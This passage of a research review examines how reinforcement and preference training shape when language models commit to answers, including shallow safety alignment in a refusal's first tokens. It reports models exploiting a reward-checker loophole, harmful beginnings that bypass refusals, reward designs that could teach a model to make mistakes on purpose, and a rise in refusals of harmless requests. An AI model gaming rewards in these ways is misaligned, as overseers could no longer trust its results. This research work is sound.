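Some of the tendency to commit early exists before such training. Premature confidence on chemistry questions increased with size among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters that had not had any reinforcement learning, even when only correct answers were counted. This may be because larger models can answer more of the questions without working them out. If so, some of these early commitments would not be premature in the sense used here.

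### Reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility

Gai and colleagues name two factors that determine how prematurely confident a model becomes. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate the model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it commits early. They estimate it by training a separate model for each behavior and comparing the two models' accuracy. Reasoning accessibility is how likely the model is to produce gradual reasoning early in training.

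In the guessing example, the utility is high because a model that always worked and always made the good second move would succeed 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for guessing. This 50-point gap does not depend on $p$. But training responds to the gap for the current model, which is $0.6p - 0.1$ and is negative when $p$ is below $1/6$. Training can therefore push a model toward guessing even on a task where it would succeed much more often once it learned to reason well.

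Accessibility is close to $p$ but also depends on $q$, because gradual reasoning requires the model both to start working through a problem and to do it well. Training makes the model work through problems more often if it rarely does so but succeeds when it does, and less often if it does so frequently but badly.

The evidence for the two factors comes from four versions of Countdown, compared in pairs. Premature confidence was lower in the version with higher accessibility when the pair had similar utility, and in the version with higher utility when the pair had similar accessibility. Gai and colleagues also found that accessibility fell as the puzzles got harder, and they think this is why hard problems lead to early commitment.

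Their score for premature confidence makes this last finding difficult to interpret. It multiplies the rate of correct forced answers at each of six points by a weight that falls from +0.5 at the start to −0.5 at the end, then adds up the results. A response whose rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 scores −0.7, while a response that is correct from the start or never finds the correct answer scores 0. A harder puzzle therefore raises the average score simply because the model fails more often. After ordinary GRPO training, the average score was −0.276 on a version where the model solved 79 percent of the puzzles and −0.018 on one where it solved 19 percent.

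### Where reinforcement learning changes a response

If training mainly affected early commitments, the model's probabilities should change most near the start of a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured these changes in two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with GRPO and one with its variant DAPO. It compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the original model's at every position in the trained model's responses to competition mathematics problems.

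The two models gave almost the same probabilities at more than 98 percent of positions after GRPO and more than 83 percent after DAPO. On average, the difference was largest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, though individual responses varied widely. The researchers associate the early peak with choices between broad approaches, and the late rise with formatting and the decision to stop.

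The tokens that changed had a strong effect on accuracy. Inserting a small proportion of the trained model's tokens into the original model's responses gradually recovered the gains from training, and inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's responses removed them. These tests covered changed tokens wherever they occurred, so they don't show how much of the gain came from changes at the start of the response.

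The early peak is not evidence of earlier commitment, because a model that had learned to begin with a careful plan would show the same peak as one that had learned to begin with an answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses and uses no reward, also changed the start of responses more than the rest, although it changed responses more overall than reinforcement learning did. The peak may partly reflect the number of acceptable ways to begin a response.

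*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined whether the changes helped in small models that solve puzzles through explicit sequences of moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves. On harder ones, it more often brought out correct moves that the model had hardly ever made, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves.

### Training that lengthens reasoning

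Equally good evidence shows that training has also moved models away from quick answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that is almost the reverse of the guessing example. A model sees 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. It can answer immediately, which amounts to guessing and is right half the time, or write out the running product, which is easy to learn and almost always leads to the right answer.

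When a quarter of the training examples showed the running product, the model wrote it out in a quarter of its sampled responses, but its default was to guess. Reinforcement learning that scored only the final answer quickly raised its accuracy from chance to 100 percent, and its responses grew from one number to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model and a reward that also checks the written steps, each round of training doubles the odds of a long response. If 5 percent of responses are long at first, four rounds are enough to make them the default.

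In terms of the guessing example, $q$ was low but $p$ was close to 1. The model seldom worked through the problem, but it nearly always succeeded when it did, so training reinforced working through it. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, after training it on examples of which only 5 percent showed any reasoning. Reinforcement learning failed when the model had not already learned to show its working, as happened with products of seven-digit numbers when 10 percent of the examples showed the working. If reinforcement learning started too early on the ±1 task, responses could grow longer without becoming reliable.

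Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found more revision after training in models that already knew how to reason. They switched off the optional long thinking section in Qwen3 models and trained them with GRPO on mathematics. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on competition problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, and the average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" increased from 1.3 to 13.0 per response, or almost fourfold per thousand tokens.

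Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to reasoning that the model already used when its thinking section was switched on. Among responses to the same question, those that GRPO favoured also looked more like this reasoning. Here reasoning was accessible and more accurate, so both factors that Gai and colleagues name favoured it.

A model may keep checking an answer it has already settled on, so more words of doubt do not necessarily mean a later commitment. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that words related to checking became more common during training, both before and after the answer first appeared. The increase before the answer may reflect a more careful choice of answer.

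*Parallel-R1* (2025) trained a model that can open a block in which it follows several lines of thought side by side. As training went on, these blocks moved towards the end of the response, and the model used them less to search for an answer and more to verify one. The researchers attribute this to a reward that depends mainly on the final answer. The model may have settled on an answer with less exploration, but they did not measure when it settled.

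Only one of these comparisons measured commitment directly at successive stages of training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested Olmo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning with checked answers. Each version wrote solutions to 77 addition problems, then gave forced answers based on all three versions' solutions. A model counted as committed from the point where its forced answer became correct and stayed correct.

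Commitment came late for every combination of writer and reader. Halfway through the reasoning, 0 to 18.8 percent of cases had settled, and after 80 percent of it, 0 to 44.4 percent had. The results showed no sign of a general shift to earlier commitment after reinforcement learning. But late commitment on this measure does not mean that the model needed the reasoning. Many forced answers were correct before the reasoning began, became wrong during it and were correct again near the end. The wrong answers may have been partial results, given because the model was stopped in the middle of a calculation.

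### The reward or its spread?

Other experiments show that the reward alone can change how early a model commits, even when credit is spread the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems that had a loophole. In one version, each question's number was its answer. In another, the checker also accepted any multiple of 5. Responses that relied on a loophole tended to be confident early, while confidence rose more gradually in ordinary responses. Exact credit would not have prevented this, because if a leaked answer makes guessing succeed nearly every time, guessing is the best opening for that reward.

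*Drop the Act* compared three rewards for training on coding problems. With ordinary GRPO, a classifier flagged 26.7 percent of responses as continuing after the answer had settled. With a small penalty for length, the figure was 37.4 percent, although the margins of error overlap. Withholding the reward from responses with a high classifier score lowered it to 7.6 percent. Every token in a response received the same weight in all three cases, so any differences came from the reward.

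We found no experiment that kept the reward fixed, varied only the credit rule and measured the commitment point. The comparisons of VinePPO with PPO and of MCPO with GRPO kept the reward fixed, but neither measured the commitment point.

Such an experiment would also have to separate two ways in which commitment can change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how the average level $T$ of any trait changes in one training step:

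$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ is how strongly a response shows the trait, $\omega$ is the response's new probability divided by its old one, and $\Delta s$ is the change in $s$ for the same text. If the trait is early commitment, the first term reflects responses that settle on an answer early becoming more common. The second reflects the trained model settling earlier on the same text, perhaps because it can now work out the answer after reading less of it. One way to separate the two effects is to have each version of Olmo-3 read the others' solutions.

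The formula also shows that training can increase early commitment without rewarding it, if early commitment tends to occur in the responses that training reinforces. In a test on a small model, the formula closely predicted how the tendency to follow a user's wrong hints changed during training. But using it to predict whether a trait will rise or fall requires first measuring a covariance.

The GRPO results therefore cannot separate the effect of a final reward from the effect of spreading it evenly over the output. Reasoning may have vanished in Countdown because the model still reasoned badly and got more reward by guessing, which exact credit assignment would not have changed. Other possible causes are the noise from uniform credit, which can reinforce a run of lucky guesses, and GRPO's clipping and normalisation.

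## Why do preference and safety training mostly change the opening of a response?

A refusal is one of the clearest early commitments, and safety training works largely by changing the first few words of a response. Given a harmful request, a chat model and its base model assign very different probabilities to the first tokens of the response, but differ much less on later ones. Preference training on ordinary requests produces a similar pattern. This could happen because the opening determines the score, because gradients weaken along the sequence, or because good and bad responses already differ most at the start.

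### Measuring the change at each position

The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the next token the same probabilities and grows as they disagree:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence between the base and chat models was far higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern the researchers called shallow safety alignment.

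They also found that a few opening words can be enough to prevent most harmful responses. The Llama base model, which has had no safety training, responded harmfully to 68.6 percent of the requests. When they started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make them likely to start one.

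*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer profile for Llama-3.1-8B. The divergence falls from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens, so the later tokens have changed too, though much less.

The pattern also appears outside refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model before and after DPO on 1,000 general instructions, and again the two diverged most in the early tokens. Those tokens often frame the answer, but nobody appears to have measured framing separately.

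An early peak in divergence can appear without any training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small Qwen3 model with the same model with safety instructions in its prompt. On 500 harmful examples, the divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here", diverged more than their position alone would explain. The peak may therefore partly mark where cautious and compliant responses diverge, whether the caution comes from training or a prompt.

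### When the opening fixes the score

Young explains the pattern with the harm horizon, the earliest position after which the harm score of a response can no longer change. Beyond it every value change is zero, so by the gradient theorem described earlier, the expected gradient is zero too. The explanation also covers less clear-cut cases. If $G_t$ is the expected gradient from position $t$ and $D_t$ the value change there, then

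$$\lVert G_t \rVert^2 \leq F \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[D_t^2\big]$$

where $F$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the token's probabilities. Positions that barely affect the score get weak gradients. Young also shows that, when training penalises drift from the base model and the reward has only a small influence, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to $\mathbb{E}[D_t^2]$. This result ignores the side effects that come from sharing parameters between positions.

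The proof assumes that the score depends only on the text, that the prompt is fixed, and that the model trains on its own responses. The conclusion that later tokens get no gradient also requires that the model cannot change course in a way that affects the score. Real models sometimes do, so the outcome can remain undecided well past the opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat still ended up with a harmless response in 58 percent of cases after the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and in 43 percent after the first 40.

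A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model refuses immediately with probability $a$. Otherwise it starts to comply, but turns back with probability $r$. Either kind of refusal earns 1 and full compliance earns 0, so the expected reward is $J = a + (1-a)r$. If training adjusts the log-odds of each choice separately, the expected gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \operatorname{logit} a} = a(1-a)(1-r), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \operatorname{logit} r} = (1-a)\,r(1-r)$$

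The gradient for turning back is $r/a$ times the gradient for refusing immediately. Both shrink as immediate refusals become common, because fewer responses begin to comply. The table shows what the model has learned once immediate refusals have risen from 50 to 99 percent, if training follows these gradients in very small steps.

| Chance of turning back at the start | Chance of turning back at the end |
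|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 2% | 2.2% |
| 0% | 0% |

Only the last row has a harm horizon at the opening. A model learns almost nothing about turning back if it rarely does so initially, but learns a good deal if it does so in a fifth of cases. Young's claim that standard objectives cannot produce deeper change, however well optimised, is therefore too strong. The practical problem remains, though, because a model that nearly always refuses immediately gets almost no practice at turning back. Qi, Panda and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

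Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the harm horizon directly in *ShallowDefend*. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. In one version, GRPO rewarded the model if the decision matched the known nature of the conversation and some reply followed. The decision therefore almost completely determined the reward, so the content of the reply had practically no expected gradient of its own. As Young's theory predicts, training mostly affected the brief deliberation before the reply.

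The replies still improved, because they followed the decision. Even before training, forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time. Training raised the Llama model's average proportion of safe responses on five sets of multi-turn conversations from 66.3 to 90.4 percent. But strengthening an early commitment to refuse can also make the model refuse when it shouldn't. On one test, refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.0 to 20.4 percent.

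### Do gradients weaken along the sequence?

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of training. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, and that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that produce them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

Neither argument works well for a transformer. Token 500 passes through the same number of layers as token 5, and attention connects it directly to every earlier token, so the gradient's path doesn't have to lengthen with position as it does in an LSTM. Gradients from later predictions do flow back through the internal representations of early tokens, but they serve to improve the later predictions. The same parameters are used at every position, so there is no separate set of "early" parameters to benefit. The standard supervised loss also weights every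 position equally, as Fu and colleagues note.

Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position but don't report measuring it in their main text. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured it while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on text that contradicted its safety training. The gradients and the loss were both much larger at the first few tokens. If the model gives the next token of a training example probability $p$, the supervised loss pushes up that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) with a gradient of size $1-p$. This is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1 percent and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99 percent. Early gradients can therefore be larger because the model gave the opening tokens low probability, even if the training signal doesn't weaken along the sequence.

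The predictability of later tokens better explains why training without a reward also changes the opening most. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once the first words of a refusal are in place, the base model can predict the rest, so it learns little from those later words. They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the late gradients in both supervised training and DPO are at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With small enough training steps, the later probabilities also stay close to those of the base model.

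Their measurements support a weaker version of this. On 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty the theorem assumes. At $p = 0.5$, a token still receives half the maximum force. A refusal can also run to hundreds of tokens, so predictability alone does not explain why the later ones change so little.

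Other experiments show that training can reach later tokens:

- *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety, using rewards that a program can check. On safety prompts, the divergence from the base model stayed high along the response, while on general prompts it was low.
- Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the DPO loss but ordered the examples from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages. They measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction grew from 3.3 to 9.0.

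The DPO result is less decisive than it looks. Even ordinary DPO had changed later tokens considerably, since a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely. The new method increased the reduction 2.7-fold between positions 20 and 100, but it also roughly tripled the total reduction over the whole response. It changed the model more at nearly every position without shifting the change towards later ones. However, the models did recover more often from a harmful beginning, so the late changes had some bearing on safety.

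### Does the preference signal come early?

If the opening of a response already shows whether people will prefer it, a learner needs little of the rest. *Shallow Preference Signals* gives the example of two responses to a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. One begins with the right answer and the other with the wrong one, so the first sentence is enough to choose between them.

To test this, the researchers kept only the opening of each response in the training pairs, cutting both responses to the same fraction of their length. They trained reward models on three sets of pairs and measured how often these models preferred the better response on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on Skywork, one of the three sets. The last row gives that model's length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent.

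| Training data and measure | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, reward model accuracy | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback, reward model accuracy | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow, reward model accuracy | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| Skywork, DPO win rate | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 21.1% |

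Discarding half of each response barely reduced overall performance. With only the first quarter, though, the DPO model did no better than before training, when its win rate was 21.5 percent. Accuracy in some categories also changed much more than the average. For the reward model trained on Skywork, halving the responses lowered accuracy on chat from 80.7 to 73.2 percent and raised it on reasoning from 70.4 to 77.7 percent.

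In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on full responses picked the preferred response 88 percent of the time, and those trained on only the first tenth of each response did so 70.5 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the first tenth accounts for a little over half of the accuracy above chance.

These experiments show that the second half of a response adds little once a model has the first half, but not that the signal is concentrated at the start. If a careless writer makes mistakes throughout a response, either half would be enough to detect the carelessness, and the researchers did not train on the second halves alone. A signal spread over the first 40 or 50 percent of a response also cannot explain a change concentrated in the first 20 tokens.

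The opening of a response may also predict its quality without affecting it. In data from several writers, for example, the first sentence may reveal who wrote the response, and so predict its score. A better test of influence is to let the DPO model write only the first tokens and the model it was trained from write the rest. In experiments, this gave more reward for the same total divergence than mixing the two models' probabilities at every token. The DPO model's opening therefore improves what follows, at least according to the reward model that scored the responses.

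### Observations that would separate the explanations

How reward is spread over tokens cannot be the only cause of the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to spread, yet in *Sparse but Critical* it also changed the start of responses most. DPO's loss does not favour the opening either, because it gives every token in a response the same weight, positive if the response was preferred and negative if it was rejected.

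The remaining explanations differ in what they predict for experiments that change where the decision or the useful information falls.

| Experiment | The opening fixes the score | Gradients weaken along the sequence | The preference signal comes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the decision to the middle of the response | the largest change moves with it | the largest change stays at the start | the largest change moves only if the signal does |
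| Run DPO on pairs with identical first halves | change begins where the responses part | little change anywhere | change begins where the responses part |
| Score many continuations of the same opening | nearly equal scores | no prediction | scores may vary |
| Train a reward model on second halves only | no prediction | no prediction | accuracy falls sharply |

The second experiment would be especially informative because DPO compares the log-probabilities of two whole responses, so an opening shared by both cancels exactly. Any change to the opening would then have to be a side effect of training the later tokens.

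Existing results cover only parts of this table. Ma and colleagues placed the decision after a short assessment, but still close to the start. Qi, Panda and colleagues observed harmless endings after harmful beginnings, which shows that scores can vary after the same kind of opening, but they did not sample many continuations of each opening. None of the studies discussed here trained on pairs with identical first halves or on second halves alone.

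## Which changes to training reduce premature commitment?

The clearest reduction so far comes from a method that lowers the reward for responses that could have given the right answer early on. Other methods change the text the model practises from, so that it learns to recover from a bad beginning. Distributing the same reward more accurately is the weakest candidate, because it can leave the incentive to guess in place.

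### When a better spread is not enough

In the guessing example, exact credit favoured guessing while the model was still bad at working problems out. More accurate credit helps when working the problem out is already the better opening but there are too few training samples to show it. If guessing is still the better opening, more accurate credit only reinforces guessing with a less noisy signal.

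Some ways of spreading a reward across steps could encourage early answers. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a length penalty among the steps of a response according to how much each step raises the probability of the correct answer. Steps that add nothing new get no reward. A lucky guess in the first step would get most of the credit for progress, and the checks in steps 6 to 9 of the counting problem would get none, even though a failed check would have exposed a mistake.

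### Progressive confidence shaping

Gai and colleagues add a penalty for early confidence to GRPO:

1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and GRPO gives each its usual weight.
2. The method cuts each response at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its reasoning.
3. At each cut, the model answers ten times, and the method records the fraction of correct answers. (For mathematics and science, it reads the probability of the correct answer directly.)
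4. It multiplies the six fractions by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 and adds up the results.
5. It multiplies this sum by a coefficient $\eta$ and subtracts the product from the weight of every token in the response.

If $c_{i,k}$ is the fraction of correct answers at cut $k$ of response $i$, and $v_k$ is the multiplier for that cut, the new weight is

$$\tilde w_i = w_i - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} v_k\, c_{i,k}$$

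The method changes the reward but still gives every token in a response the same weight. Because it also changes the total reward, RUDDER's guarantee that the best policy stays the same no longer applies.

A negative sum acts as a bonus. The table gives the sum for responses whose forced answers are all wrong before a certain cut and all correct from that cut on.

| First cut with correct answers | Sum |
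|---|---|
| 0% (before any reasoning) | 0 |
| 20% | −0.5 |
| 40% | −0.8 |
| 60% | −0.9 |
| 80% | −0.8 |
| 100% | −0.5 |
| never | 0 |

The largest bonus goes to a response that finds the answer just after the middle. Finding it only at the very end earns no more than finding it within the first fifth.

Gai and colleagues tested the method on a hard version of Countdown, with four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 19.1 percent of the puzzles after ordinary GRPO and 61.1 percent with the penalty. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2 to 81.4 percent.

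Some of the gain could come from partial credit, since a failed response also earns a bonus if the model could have answered correctly late in its reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers applied the penalty only to correct responses. Accuracy on the hard version was still 24.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights. On the hard version, $\eta$ was 0.01, so the penalty changed a weight by at most 0.009, while GRPO gives a weight of about 2.6 to the only correct response in a group of eight. A small change may be enough if it determines whether a run keeps or loses its reasoning, as in the guessing example, where a small difference in starting skill led to very different outcomes. If so, ordinary GRPO runs could also differ widely from one another. The paper gives GRPO's accuracy on the hard version as 19.1 percent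 in one place and about 30 percent in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain without repeated runs.

Confidence did build up later. The average sum on the hard puzzles fell from −0.018 to −0.298, but much of that fall came from solving more of them. Dividing the sum by accuracy gives a rough figure per solved puzzle, which fell from −0.09 to −0.49 on the hard puzzles and from −0.35 to −0.55 on the easier version. Some fall was expected because the method trains on this sum.

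The results in mathematics are more modest. On AIME 2025, the number of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 64 attempts (Pass@64) rose from 11 to 13 out of 30 (36.7 to 43.3 percent). In a more informative test on 500 hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in a single attempt rose from 32.2 to 35.1 percent. On science questions, three models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points. No model in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

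Gai and colleagues also added misleading hints to mathematics problems. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned the hint in 22.2 percent of its responses to AIME problems, up from 15.2 percent. They take this as a sign of more faithful reasoning. However, a program counted the mentions by matching text patterns, and a mention does not show whether the hint influenced the answer.

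### Does the penalty punish knowing the answer?

A model should not lose reward for being able to answer an easy question from the start, and the method partly avoids this problem. At the first cut the response is still empty, so the fraction of correct answers is the same for every response to the prompt, apart from sampling noise. This term acts as a baseline and does not change the expected gradient. If the model also answers correctly at every later cut, all its responses get the same sum and the penalty has no effect on training.

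The objection is stronger when the responses differ. Suppose the model can already answer correctly, but one response begins with a confusing passage that makes the forced answers wrong at 20 and 40 percent, and they are correct again from 60 percent. Its sum is −0.4, while a response that stays correct gets 0. The confusing response earns more, so training could teach a model to obscure an answer it could already give.

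The available evidence does not suggest this happened. In the smallest model tested on science questions, the proportion of responses with a reasoning flaw fell from 71 to 59 percent, and among correct responses alone it fell from 58.3 to 43.4 percent. But these figures come from a judging model that checks for faulty logic and may not detect stalling.

### Rewarding revision and delaying the answer

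Another way to change the reward is to favor correcting a wrong first answer. The second training stage in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the answers before and after revision. It gives a bonus for correcting a wrong answer, a mild penalty for a revision that leaves a wrong answer wrong, and a strong penalty for making a correct answer wrong. Revising a correct answer unnecessarily also reduces the reward.

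Under this reward, a response that starts with a mistake and corrects it gets a bonus on top of the accuracy reward, so it scores higher than a response that is correct from the start. A model that can reliably correct itself could therefore learn to make mistakes on purpose. An earlier stage trains the first answers, but the incentive returns in the second stage unless training leaves the first answer out of the update.

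Yeom and colleagues' tests of diffusion models provide the best controlled evidence for delaying an answer, but the delay took place during generation and involved no training. Two of the three gains were also smaller than the 5-point effect the researchers had used to plan the experiment's size.

### Training from resets

A reset returns to a point inside a finished response and writes the rest again. In Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, the model writes its reasoning as separate steps, and training proceeds as follows:

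1. Sample responses to a prompt until one fails.
2. Choose a step in the failed response. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks it at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model itself to name the first wrong step.
3. Keep the text before that step and sample four new continuations. Four ordinary responses to the prompt form a second group.
4. Compare rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
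5. Update the model, but leave the text that the continuations share out of the gradient.

The four continuations start from the same text, so any difference in their rewards must come from what follows it. Their average reward estimates the value of the text up to the reset point. Subtracting this average from each reward removes the noise from earlier tokens, but every token within a continuation still gets the same weight.

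Samanta and colleagues prove that resetting to well-chosen points has an advantage over resetting to random ones. They call a point improvable if some next step there would raise the expected reward by at least a set amount. Let $p$ be the proportion of visited points that are improvable. Compared with random resets, using a perfect test to find improvable points multiplies the number of continuations needed by $p^2$ and the guaranteed improvement per update by $1/(2p)$. If a tenth of the points are improvable, training needs a hundredth as many continuations, and the guaranteed improvement per update is five times as large.

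The theorem covers a single update and compares perfect resets with random ones, so it does not prove that SRPO beats GRPO. To test whether it does, the researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad problems. SRPO had the best result on seven of ten tests with the 14-billion-parameter model and on six of ten with the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO. The table shows the larger model's results on four of the tests, averaged over three runs.

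| Test | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| Materials science | 30.0% | 29.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

SRPO did not improve results on the kind of problem it trained on, and its largest gains came in subjects absent from training. Better credit for mathematical steps therefore probably does not explain those gains. The physics results also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for SRPO. A separate programming test gives stronger support, since SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times as fast and ended with a higher one.

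### Do resets reach the opening?

Resets mostly train what comes after the opening. In the programming test, responses averaged about 17 steps, and SRPO's resets were concentrated in the early and middle steps. Samanta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to locate the first real error. About half of SRPO's resets were at or before it, and the rest came after it, so their continuations started from a prefix that already contained the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases after a clean prefix and in 16.3 percent after a faulty one.

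Even a well-placed reset gives the shared opening no credit or blame, because the update excludes that text. If the first step is wrong, the reset returns to the prompt, and the new group is an ordinary GRPO group. The model therefore learns which opening to choose mainly from the four ordinary responses.

Resets could still reduce guessing indirectly. In the guessing example, a reset to the point just after the decision to work gives the model four more attempts at the second move. If it learns that move, working becomes a better first move than guessing. But the reset has to start from a failed response in which the model chose to work, so resets stop helping once the model almost always guesses.

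### Practising from a bad beginning

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to problems that a model already solves nearly every time, from which it normally learns little. The researchers took a rare wrong response to each of 2,147 problems and cut it at the point from which the model recovered about half the time. They then trained the model to solve the problems from those points.

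The average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6 to 44.5 percent. Ordinary training on the same problems reached 40.7 percent, which is good evidence that the choice of starting point caused the improvement. The trained model recovered better from misleading beginnings but benefited less from correct ones. It apparently became somewhat more likely to abandon its early reasoning, whether or not it was sound.

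Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, let the model abandon a response altogether. They cut its responses at random points and had it continue from each cut, either to a final answer or to a decision to start again. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A restart earns the estimated chance of solving the problem from scratch:

$$r_{\text{restart}} = P(\text{correct})\,\frac{1 - P(\text{restart})^R}{1 - P(\text{restart})}$$

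The probabilities come from continuations of the other cuts, and $R$, the maximum number of restart rounds, is 5. If 40 percent of those continuations are correct and 30 percent restart, a restart receives a reward of 0.57, so the model should restart whenever its chance of success from the current point is below 57 percent.

This option can reverse the preference for guessing. Take the model that makes a good second move 10 percent of the time, guesses half of the time and succeeds in 38 percent of its attempts overall. After a bad second move its chance is 30 percent, so restarting is better. If it can recognise a bad move and may restart once, working now succeeds with probability

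$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.38 = 0.432$$

This is higher than the 40 percent for guessing, so even exact credit would now favour working.

Training raised the rate of restarts from 0.5 percent to over 30 percent. On five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO, the GRPO variant, when both methods generated about the same amount of text in training. But the models could restart during the tests until they reached an answer, which gave them extra attempts. When Wang and colleagues counted each restart as an attempt and took a majority vote, their method did better than DAPO beyond 64 attempts but could do worse with only a few.

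### Recovery penalties

For safety training, Young proposes an objective that keeps the training signal alive after a response has begun badly. It adds a penalty for failing to turn back:

$$\mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - P(y_t \in \mathcal{R} \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is a set of harmful beginnings, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that signal a return to safe behaviour. The penalty has strength $\mu$ and fades along the response at a rate set by $\gamma$. Because the harmful beginnings come from $Q$, the model keeps practising recovery even after it has learned to always refuse immediately.

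Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution raises the log-odds of a recovery token by $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$. If the base model gives such tokens a probability of 1 percent and $\mu$ is 3, the probability rises to 17 percent at every position when $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma = 0.95$, it rises to only 1.3 percent at the fiftieth token. Protecting later positions therefore requires a larger change from the base model, which may weaken some of its abilities.

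Young proves these results but does not test the objective. A model could satisfy it by writing "Sorry" and then continuing with the harmful answer, because the penalty depends only on the next token. Young also notes that stopping halfway is sometimes worse than finishing the response and adding context.

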